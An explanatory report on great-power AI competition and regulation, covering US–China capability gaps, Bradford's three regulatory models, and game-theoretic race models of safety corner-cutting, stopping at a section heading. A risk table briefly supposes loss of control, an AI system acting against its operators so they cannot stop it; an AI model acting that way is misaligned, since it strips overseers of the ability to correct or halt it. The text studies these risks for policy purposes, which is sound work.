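# AI Risk and Regulation in Great-Power Technology Competition

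## What are states competing for, and where does risk come in?

Great-power competition over artificial intelligence (AI) is the rivalry among the most powerful states to build the best AI systems, use them, and write the rules that govern them. The United States and China are the main rivals. The European Union (EU) also competes, though more through its market and laws than through its AI companies. The rivalry took shape in the late 2010s, when governments began to publish national strategies. China announced in 2017 that it meant to lead the world in AI, and the EU followed with a strategy in 2018 and the United States in 2019. Smuha (2021), in *From a ‘Race to AI’ to a ‘Race to AI Regulation’*, noted that every government wanted to lead and that each already claimed to lead in something. Such claims are easy to make because AI has no agreed definition, and a government can broaden its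 own to improve its figures.

Many people call this contest a race, although neither governments nor companies have a clear idea of what winning would look like, according to Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*. The word still shapes policy. The White House titled its AI plan "Winning the Race", and 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, as arguing that with a lead of only six to nine months, "every month counts".

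### What states hope to gain

The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) lists productivity, military leadership and global influence as the prizes. Most governments probably think about productivity most, and they fear missing out as much as they want the gain. An expert group advising the European Commission warned in 2019 that the EU would forgo €400 billion in added value by 2030 if it did nothing. Investors have put their money mainly into the United States, where private AI investment reached $285.9 billion, according to Stanford's AI Index figures reported in Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026).

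Armed forces want AI for intelligence, cyber operations and weapons. In 2017, the US military began using machine learning to identify people and objects in drone video, and Chinese military officials have said they want to use commercial AI to catch up with the strongest foreign forces. Much of the technology is the same for civilian and military uses. A model that finds flaws in software can help a company repair its own systems or help an intelligence service break into someone else's. A government therefore cannot easily promote the civilian use while holding back the military one.

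Influence is harder to measure. A country whose companies supply the world's AI services gains revenue and the power to cut customers off. A country also benefits when others copy its laws, because its companies already comply with them.

### The risks, and who bears them

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sorts the dangers of general-purpose AI into misuse, malfunctions and "systemic" risks that come from wide use across a society. To study rivalry between states, it helps to divide these dangers a little further and ask whether the harm falls at home or abroad.

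| Risk | Example | Where the harm falls |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by criminals or terrorists | Fraud, cyberattacks, help in designing a pathogen | Crosses borders easily |
| Accidents | A wrong medical diagnosis | Mostly where people use the system |
| Loss of control | A system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it | Possibly everywhere |
| Military escalation | An automated system misreads an event and a clash follows | Crosses borders by its nature |
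| Social harm | Discrimination, surveillance, lost jobs | Mostly at home, though meddling in foreign elections is an exception |

The evidence for these risks is uneven. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates it strongest for misuse, where recorded incidents, especially cyberattacks and fraud, are numerous and rising fast. For biological weapons, it relies on a warning from an international group of experts, who judge that AI is lowering the skill an attacker needs. A catastrophic loss of control and a war started by an AI system remain predictions. That is no reason to ignore them, but a government that regulates against them relies more on argument than on a record of harm.

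The last column of the table matters because it affects what a government will do unprompted. If a country leaves a dangerous product unregulated, its own citizens usually suffer, so it has a reason to act, and foreigners benefit when it does. Smuha describes three cases in which a state may not act. It may build a system purely for use abroad, such as a cyber weapon. It may not regard the effect as harmful, since governments that place little value on privacy will not protect it for anyone else's sake. Or it may fail to notice slow damage, such as damage to the environment. Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an externality, and national rules alone handle externalities badly.

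The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that Chinese officials were warning of AI-driven threats to security and governance and that concern was growing in Washington, while companies in both countries kept releasing stronger models.

### Where the competitors stand in late 2026

American companies lead in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into a single capability score, finds that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Those figures run to December 2025, but later estimates are close to them. 80,000 Hours puts the gap at about six and a half months in December 2026, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat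 as models may fall behind*, thinks it may grow to nine.

Other measures make the two countries look almost level. Stanford's AI Index found a 2.7% difference between the best American and Chinese models in the spring. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence reported a 3% gap on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, where a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 81.1 and the best from the American company Anthropic scored 83.4. These figures and Epoch's can all be right, because a few points on a test may represent half a year of work, and models can be close on one kind of task but far apart on another. The British and American governments' AI testing institutes examined Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. One of their tests required a model to turn a known software flaw into a working attack, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi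 K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall and the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

Months are probably the better unit for policy, since they indicate how soon one country will have a capability that the other already has. But Epoch counts from public release, and American companies often keep their best models in-house for a while. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* therefore adds two months to the American lead.

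China's particular strength is in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a Mozilla count in which seven of the ten models that developers used most in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services, were Chinese open-weight models. These models are cheap and perform well. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report Epoch AI's estimate that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones during 2026, and six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Despite their models' popularity, China's six leading AI companies together earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. For regulators, the important fact about an open-weight model is that no government can recall it once people have downloaded it.

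China is close behind the United States even though American companies have roughly 16 times as much computing power, an advantage that comes partly from US controls on chip exports. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, and that Chinese companies make up half of it through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The evidence behind the estimate for distillation is thin, so it is best treated as a rough figure. China also generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that this matters little while advanced chips remain the scarce input.

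Europe has no company at the AI frontier, and its influence comes from its consumers. Foreign firms that want to sell to them must follow EU law. Some of these firms then follow it everywhere, or their own legislatures copy it, a pattern called the "Brussels effect".

Russia matters less for regulation than its military power might suggest. President Putin said in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world, but Russia has no frontier developer, and its market is too small for foreign companies to redesign their products around Russian law. It matters because of how it uses AI in war and its voice in international bodies.

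### Three models of regulation

*Digital Empires*, by the legal scholar Anu Bradford (2024), is the best-known account of how these powers regulate. It distinguishes three models for regulating the digital economy as a whole, including AI.

The American model is market-driven. The government relies on companies to innovate, gives great weight to free speech and intervenes mainly for national security. Critics say this has left people open to surveillance and manipulation by private firms. China's model is state-driven. The government wants technological strength, social stability and control over what citizens say to one another. It regulated its technology companies lightly while they grew, enlisted them in surveillance and censorship, and later used competition law to reduce the power of the largest. The EU's model is rights-driven and starts from privacy, dignity and fair markets. Its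 opponents, many of them American companies, blame it for Europe's shortage of technology giants and say its rules on online content threaten free speech.

Bradford notes that each model contains parts of the others, and that the labels describe what a government falls back on when it faces a hard choice. But the American label fits less well than it did. *The Big AI State* (Chen, 2026) shows the Trump administration taking on part of the financial risk of new data centres, opening foreign markets for American AI infrastructure and buying shares in key suppliers. The Council on Foreign Relations contrasts President Biden's industrial policy, which offered tax credits and grants to whole sectors, with Trump's interventions in single firms outside any economic crisis. A defender of the model could classify all this as a national security exception, though the exception would then cover a good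 part of the policy.

The labels also do not predict who regulates first. China adopted binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI between 2022 and 2023, while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act. In a critical review of Bradford's book, Huq (2025) questions whether states' ideas about regulation explain their behaviour in a geopolitical contest at all. Bradford's view has also shifted somewhat. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *After the Fall of the American Digital Empire*, she described American influence as fading, so that the choice that matters is increasingly between European and Chinese rules. However, The American Bazaar reported that she still used all three models at a summit in India in 2026.

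### The race to regulate

Smuha argued in 2021 that the "race to AI" was also bringing a "race to AI regulation". In her account, a country gains from AI only if people use it, and people are reluctant to use systems they do not trust. Rules that make AI safer and clarify developers' legal position can therefore help a country compete.

A country may also benefit from regulating first. Suppose country A sets requirements for AI systems. Its own companies learn to meet them, and so must any company from country B that sells in A. Those exporters bear a compliance cost that B's domestic firms avoid, so they press their government to adopt similar rules. When B does, A's companies have a head start in complying. Smuha points out that this depends on A having a large market that is open to foreign trade. B's exporters could also press their government to oppose A's rules instead of copying them.

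She then asks whether regulatory competition, in which governments design their rules with an eye to one another's, is possible, real and desirable.

She doubts that regulatory competition over AI is possible. The theory was first applied to towns competing for residents, and it predicts good rules only under certain conditions. One condition is met, because states still make their own AI law. But outsiders struggle to compare whole legal systems, the EU needs cooperation among 27 members to change course, and companies cannot cheaply move data centres and staff. Harm also spills over borders. Nobody had good data on how much any of this mattered.

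In 2021, Smuha saw little sign of a race to the bottom, in which each government weakens its rules for fear of losing ground to laxer ones. She saw limited agreement instead. The OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies, adopted AI principles in May 2019, and a month later the G20, including the United States, China and Russia, endorsed a version of them. But the principles were voluntary, and states can sign voluntary principles without giving anything up, so they are weak evidence that a race to the bottom was not coming. Governments also competed inside such bodies, with Washington and Beijing fighting over who would lead a new international committee on AI standards. In Verfassungsblog's *Biden, Bletchley, and the emerging international law of AI* (2023), Smuha called the regulatory race "fiercer than ever", noted that it now included binding laws, and left open whether common norms would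 prevent a race to the bottom or legitimise one.

Smuha sees both benefits and drawbacks in common rules. They give everyone some protection and remove the temptation to undercut other countries with weaker rules. But countries with different values may agree only on the weakest safeguards, a mistake in a shared rule affects every country that adopts it, and poorer countries may need different rules from rich ones. She therefore favours "co-opetition", with common rules where harm crosses borders and competition between rules elsewhere. This is difficult because the cross-border harms include cyberattacks and military AI, where states guard their freedom of action most closely.

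### What a rule can do

Regulation, meaning any binding public rule on AI or its inputs, can play three roles in this contest. It can limit danger, for example by requiring developers to test a system before selling it. It can build trust and so speed adoption, as the EU hopes when it presents ethical AI as a commercial advantage, though critics of the EU's privacy law say that law has had the opposite effect. It can also give a state an advantage over a rival. Smuha distinguishes this last use from ordinary regulatory competition and calls it "competition by regulation", in which rules serve as an economic weapon. Her example is the American ban on purchases from the Chinese company Huawei.

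One rule can serve several of these purposes, and its text may not show which mattered most to its makers. When China drafted limits on sending personal data abroad, Smuha read them as a response to real privacy concerns and probably also as cover for protecting Chinese industry.

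## Why does rivalry push states to take more risk?

If a government makes its companies spend three extra months testing an AI model for safety, a rival that skips the tests gains three months. Each side therefore has a reason to test less than it would without a rival, even though both would be safer if both tested. Researchers have built mathematical models to work out how strong this pressure is and what would weaken it.

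### A simple model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which several teams (companies or countries) compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The risk of disaster depends only on the winner's precautions, since the other teams never finish.

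A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for "enmity". When *e* is 0, the team does not mind who wins. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose there are two teams, and both know that the leader is ahead by Δ. The leader picks a safety level *s*. The follower can overtake only by setting its own safety below *s* − Δ, so it compares two options:

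- If it holds back, the leader wins. The follower gets 1 − *e* if the leader's AI works and nothing if it fails, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) on average.
- If it undercuts the leader, it wins with a safety level just under *s* − Δ. Its average payoff is the same number, because it gets 1 if its AI works.

A rival gains by undercutting the leader when *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader can therefore choose safety of at most Δ/*e* without being undercut, or complete safety if Δ/*e* is 1 or more.

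With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the highest safety level the leader can sustain is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so the probability of disaster is 0.6. If the leader tried a safety level of 0.9, the follower would get 0.45 by holding back and almost 0.7 by undercutting, so it would undercut. The leader would then lower its own safety to get back in front, and the follower would undercut again, until the leader reached 0.4. At that point the follower would get 0.2 either way and have no reason to continue.

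| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Doubling the lead cuts the risk from 0.6 to 0.2, while full enmity alone raises it to 0.8. The last row combines the two changes, which leaves the risk at 0.6. A policy that widens a country's lead but also makes its rival more hostile might therefore not reduce the risk at all. Export controls on chips could have both effects.

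Nobody can measure Δ or *e* for the United States and China, so these numbers are not forecasts. The model is more useful for showing whether each factor raises or lowers the danger. Armstrong and colleagues also found that extra teams usually add danger, and that the danger falls when skill matters much more than corner-cutting, because a team then gains little by taking risks.

### What the teams know about each other

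One might expect teams to behave better when they know more. Armstrong and colleagues found that the race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster for two teams:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full enmity, capabilities between 0 and 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
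| Enmity of 0.5, capabilities between 0 and 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

When all teams' capabilities are public, even a strong leader takes risks if a rival is close behind. When each team knows only its own capability, only a weak team takes large risks, and it wins only if the other team is weak too. Private knowledge is therefore safer than public knowledge in the first row, but it is worse in the second, where both teams are certain to be weak.

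### How much does the winner gain?

Enmity depends partly on how much the loser loses, and some people think it could lose nearly everything. Their argument starts with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as the most capable people. Because AGI could do AI research, it could help build a better system, which could build a better one still. The first country to reach AGI might then soon have superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, and with it a "decisive strategic advantage" over every other country.

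*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes fears that a superintelligence could find an enemy's submarines or build a perfect missile defence, making the enemy's nuclear weapons useless. It also reports the political scientist James Fearon's view that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the available countermeasures.

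The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the prize is much smaller, because AI has no finish line like the Moon landing and knowledge leaks quickly. OpenAI kept its methods secret when it released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024, but competitors now knew that the approach worked. DeepSeek released a similar model four months later. A leader that speeds up may therefore speed up its rivals too. In their view, a country could make its lead permanent only by conquering or permanently disabling its rival.

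Some technological leads last for decades. Arbel and Tokson cite stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines, but those depend on factories and practical know-how that are hard to copy. They accept that self-improving AI is the best argument for a lasting lead, though they expect diminishing returns and think hardware and electricity would become the bottlenecks. A commentator for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, likewise expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely if American ones reach superintelligence.

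Chinese models have so far stayed within months of American ones, which supports the sceptics. But people still did most AI research during this period, so this record doesn't rule out a larger lead later.

The pressure to take risks remains even when the race has no finish line. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that competitors may be in a perpetual race, where each tries to stay ahead and nobody ever wins. They also note that coming second can have advantages, because latecomers learn from the leader's mistakes. Each competitor still gains by cutting corners on safety as long as the race is close and being ahead brings a moderate advantage.

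### Who suffers in a disaster?

The 2013 model gives every team a payoff of 0 in a disaster. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes, this assumes that a disaster hurts all teams equally. That assumption fits a loss of control or an engineered pandemic, but it fits a faulty medical system less well, since most of the harm would stay in the country using it. The race game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) instead assumes that a setback can wipe out the winner's earnings, while the loser always keeps its own.

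Shared danger can make rivals less careful, because a follower that will suffer from the leader's mistakes anyway has less to lose by taking over. In the earlier example, the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. If the follower gets 0.5 whether or not the leader's AI fails, holding back is safe, so the follower undercuts only if the leader's safety is above 0.7. If the disaster hits both, the follower undercuts whenever the leader's safety is above 0.4.

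*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) contains equations that show how rivalry increases risk-taking. The leader pays a development cost and takes most of the prize, the follower gets a smaller share, and both pay the same cost if disaster strikes. The disaster cost therefore cancels out when a player compares going first with going second. Suppose that development costs 1, the follower gets 10% of the prize, the system works with probability 80%, and a disaster costs each player 10. Going first beats going second once the prize is worth more than about 1.6, but the leader loses on average unless the prize is worth at least about 4.2. Between those values, a player would deploy a system despite expecting a loss, because it fears that its rival will deploy first.

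*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the American–Chinese contest as this kind of race. It assumes that the two players are identical and that safety knowledge grows at a fixed rate, whatever they spend on it. Its more important assumption, shared with the 2013 model, is that someone will build the system. If both players could stop, the disaster cost would no longer cancel out, because stopping would avoid it.

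How bad a disaster would be also matters. The 2013 model fixes success at 1 and disaster at 0, so *e* is what a team loses when its rival succeeds, divided by what it loses in a disaster. If both governments came to think they would lose twice as much in a disaster, *e* would halve. In the example, the leader could then raise safety from 0.4 to 0.8.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

People often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing no matter what the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Cooperation is easier in a stag hunt, where two hunters can catch a stag together or either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other will, so cooperation depends on whether they trust each other.

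One game can turn into the other as the danger grows. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players compete for a prize of 100 and choose safe or unsafe development. Unsafe development is faster, but an unsafe winner may lose everything. The payoffs to a player who always makes the same choice are roughly:

| Player's choice | Rival's choice | Payoff at 30% risk | Payoff at 70% risk |
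|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 85 | 36 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 5 | 5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 48 | 20 |

At a 30% risk of disaster, unsafe development is the better choice whatever the rival does, so the players face a prisoner's dilemma. At 70%, each player does best by matching its rival's choice, which makes the game a stag hunt. The game changes from one to the other at a risk of about 51.5%, and above about 92.1% both players choose safety. Few people think AI is that dangerous, but in this game a disaster takes only the winner's winnings. If it did more harm, the players would have reason to choose safety at a lower risk. In the experiment, falling behind also drove players towards unsafe development.

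Askell and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI and wrote about companies, say that a player deciding whether to cooperate should weigh each payoff by how likely it thinks the rival is to cooperate. In the 70% column, a player should choose safety if it puts that chance above about 40%. In the 30% column, no amount of trust makes safety the better choice. Trust is one of five factors that help. The others are a larger gain from mutual restraint, a smaller loss from showing restraint when the rival does not, a smaller gain from cheating, and a worse outcome when both cheat. Askell and colleagues add that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but the reverse does not hold. Repeated dealings help too, because a player that cheats may face retaliation later.

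*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the rivalry is a prisoner's dilemma. It measures a state's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. If safety work slows growth in capability, each state cuts it to the minimum. But the formula for security contains no term for a disaster, so this result follows almost directly from the assumptions. The paper justifies these assumptions by saying that defeat by a rival is an immediate risk and loss of control a future one, and some governments may well think that way.

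In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) accept that supporters of racing see a prisoner's dilemma but dispute the payoffs. They argue that racing raises several risks, that people may overestimate its benefits, and that it makes the other side more likely to race.

### What if the competitors can stop?

Two models from 2026 allow for a pause. In one, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), two states decide whether to seek superintelligence. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, while pausing loses speed but adds no risk. The outcome depends on the gap between the states, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control and how certain the states are that superintelligence is possible.

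If catastrophe looks bad enough, both states pause out of self-interest. If they fear each other more than catastrophe, both race, and racing is most likely when they are nearly level. Between these cases is a stag hunt, in which each state would pause if it trusted the other to do so. The states can also act differently, with the leader pausing because it expects to win anyway and the follower racing because it sees a chance to overtake. American officials who oppose a pause seem to fear something like this last case.

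Roussel and colleagues think there is little room for a pause now but that it is growing, citing polls and open letters from experts. In one poll, 64% of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. The poll measures public opinion, but the model depends on what governments believe. Two of the paper's authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence.

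*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change how fast they develop AI at any time. Safety research advances steadily. Whenever the best AI is ahead of safety research, there is a continuing risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits, and the risk grows with the gap. The companies can race at full speed, or the leader can pause while safety catches up, which is called "pacing".

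Suppose two companies' profits would grow by 20% a year if both raced, but by only 10% if both kept to the pace of safety research, which moves half as fast. Both would then prefer pacing if racing carried a disaster risk of more than about 10% a year. Even so, either might break away if it could gain more by doing so. Fudenberg and Koh find that the companies race when risk is low and pace when it is high, and that either pattern can last when risk is in between. Faster safety research makes pacing easier, but even research that nearly keeps up with development does not always prevent a race.

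Fudenberg and Koh reach a different conclusion from the 2013 model about the effect of information. If companies can hide new capabilities for a while, pacing becomes harder, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival notices. In the 2013 model, each team chooses once, so knowing that a rival is close only gives it a reason to take risks. In the newer model, a company can also use what it knows to respond to cheating. Governments can revise their policies too, so the newer result is probably the better guide for them. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the United States and China.

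Some companies say they would prefer to slow down. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development so that safety research could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. If they meant it, they saw themselves in a stag hunt, a game in which each player prefers to cooperate as long as the others do. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the leading companies' profits.

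### The security dilemma

All these models treat hostility as fixed, but a state's actions can make its rival more hostile. In what international relations scholars call the security dilemma, one state's efforts to feel safer make another feel less safe. The second state responds, and both may end up worse off. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, thinks this describes military AI well. Making a rival less secure is dangerous because of how the rival may react, but Scharre cites the political scientist Charles Glaser's caution that it is not always a mistake, since it can deter an attack.

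Scharre's main example is speed. If one army lets machines decide faster than people can, its opponent may feel forced to do the same, even if the machines decide badly. Both sides then lose some control over how a war escalates, without gaining a lasting advantage.

AI also makes the dilemma harder to manage because states can't count it the way they count missiles. Rendall and colleagues argue that two states could each think they are ahead and go to war expecting to win. A state that thinks it is falling behind might attack early or let computers control its nuclear weapons. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo suggests that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI using chips made in Taiwan, it might move against Taiwan when it otherwise would not have. These scenarios are speculative, but they require only that a government believes in a decisive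 advantage, whether or not one exists.

There is better evidence that armed forces cut corners when they hurry. Scharre describes the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft whose development crashes killed 30 service members. Under pressure to keep to schedule, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic problem that later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, so this was not a case of foreign rivalry, but a rival would give armed forces another reason to hurry.

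### Is "race" the right word?

Scharre argues that there is no AI arms race. He uses a 1979 definition, under which two rivals are in an arms race if pressure from each other makes their military spending grow abnormally fast, at more than 10% a year instead of the normal 4–5%. In 2020, the US Defense Department spent about $5 billion on AI research and development, or 0.7% of its budget. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at about 1% and called the contest an "adoption competition", in which the better organisation wins.

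The department's AI budget request grew from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. That is about 30% a year, but the request is still too small to make total military spending grow abnormally. Scharre's test also leaves out most AI investment, because private companies make most of it and little of it goes into weapons. The test shows that the contest is not a traditional arms race, but it doesn't show whether the two countries are racing to build the most capable AI.

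In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that China is not racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Transformer's article, which draws on a paper he co-wrote, gives the evidence. China's main AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through industry. The country's latest five-year plan mentions general AI only as something to explore. The government also has not pooled the country's computing power, which a serious national effort would require.

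The article also argues that American companies benefit from the story of a race. In 2017, Altman told US intelligence officials that China had begun an AGI "Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official concluded that it was a sales pitch. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the idea of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" because believing it could make it true. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress recommended an American Manhattan Project for AGI, and a Chinese official who read that might well decide China needed one too.

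Those who think there is a race can reply that official plans are only part of the evidence. The heads of several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a path to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Roussel and colleagues take this example from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes a pause. According to Transformer, however, Chinese companies still invest a fraction of what American ones do. Governments can also change their minds. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, say only that China does not "yet" appear bent on it.

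Both views could be partly right, because two countries can compete hard without wanting the same thing. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* describes the United States as investing in an arms race while China competes more on innovation and on platforms that others build on. The 2013 model requires that safety precautions slow development and that each country loses something when the other wins, but not that both countries want superintelligence equally.

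In that model, the leader's safety depends on the follower's enmity, because the follower decides whether to undercut. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right about China, its enmity may be lower than American officials assume. With a lead of 0.2 and a follower's enmity of 0.25 instead of 0.5, the leader could maintain safety of 0.8. The United States could then be more cautious than talk of a race suggests, unless its own policies convinced China that it had to race.

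## Does regulating AI cost a country its lead?

American companies lead Chinese ones in frontier AI by roughly half a year. A rule that delayed every American model by six months could in principle erase that lead, and fear of this outcome is behind much of the opposition to AI regulation in Washington. That fear depends on the assumptions that rules cause delays of that size and that Chinese companies would keep advancing at the same speed while American ones waited.

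### Why regulation might cost the lead

Complying with rules takes money and staff time that a company could have spent on its models. If a regulator must approve a model before release, the company also earns nothing from it during the review, and a rival may have overtaken it by then. Start-ups suffer most, because they have far smaller budgets than large companies but face much the same paperwork.

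Regulation may also drive companies abroad. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects the evidence for this view in order to rebut it. OpenAI told the British government that investment would flow to countries whose rules encourage AI development. In a survey by Tech Nation, which supports British start-ups, 43% of founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad. But founders who consider moving may not do so, and Tech Nation pointed to shortages of specialist staff and capital, which regulation did not necessarily cause.

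Supporters of a lead also say it makes good regulation possible later. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) makes this argument most fully, describing two possible futures. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, which gives democratic governments "breathing room" to set the rules. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, so companies in both countries feel pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

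Anthropic thinks a large lead could last because an advantage in computing power compounds. A company with more chips can run more experiments and find better algorithms, and its better models then help build the next ones. To secure the lead, Anthropic wants the US government to tighten export controls on chips, act against distillation and promote American AI abroad. None of these measures would loosen domestic safety rules, so a government could accept everything in Anthropic's paper and still regulate its own companies.

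Anthropic has a commercial interest in policies that hold back its Chinese competitors. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), an article in the official Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called Anthropic's paper ill-timed and complained that it recommended tougher measures instead of dialogue.

### How long does a lead last?

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country should put off safety rules until it has won the race. He accepts national security as the goal but rejects the three claims that would have to be true for deregulation to serve it: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that rules slow companies substantially, and that being first brings more security than hasty deployment takes away.

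Abiri argues that leads fade, citing Stanford's figures for Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year.

The 2026 figures are less consistent. Stanford's next report put the gap at 2.7%, slightly wider than before, although the headline of Rogelberg (2026), *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI*, gave a different impression. On LiveBench, the gap fell from 15% early in the year to 9% in May and 3% in October, according to Bloomberg Intelligence figures reported by The Straits Times. But on an index compiled by the testing company Artificial Analysis, the gap was 28% in late November. Ahmed reports that the best American model scored 65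 and the best Chinese model 47.

Percentages vary this much partly because some tests are too easy to separate the best models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the spring:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (SMT 2025) | 99% | 96% |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
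| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting software in another programming language (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |

Both models score near full marks on the first two tests, so the gap would look small even if their abilities were far apart. CAISI also combined its tests into a single score, and GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than DeepSeek V4. On that scale, if DeepSeek V4 had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance.

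CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind, though it looked only two months behind on the tests that DeepSeek chose to publish. DeepSeek admitted to a lag of three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

Some evidence suggests that the gap is narrowing. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) quotes the British government's AI Security Institute as finding that recent open-weight models were four to seven months behind in cyber skills, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute said that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. However, the model was well behind in cyberattack skills in the joint British and American test.

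The gap, measured in months, has widened and narrowed since 2023 but has not closed. Abiri is right that Chinese companies soon match any given American model. But the steep fall in his figures was a poor guide to 2026, and American companies have stayed ahead by continuing to improve their models.

Improving faster would not necessarily extend American companies' lead. ChinaTalk compares Chinese companies to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader and so faces less wind. They distil American models, adopt methods that American companies have already proved, and buy specialised training data months later for much less. As Arbel and Tokson also argued, a faster leader gives its followers more to copy.

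This could change as AI takes over more AI research. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that progress had been drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. If that continues, the country with more chips should benefit most. Parrack estimates in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally capable. Such a lead could last longer than Abiri expects, but it would come from chips, and most safety rules do not reduce how many chips a company has.

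### How much do rules slow companies down?

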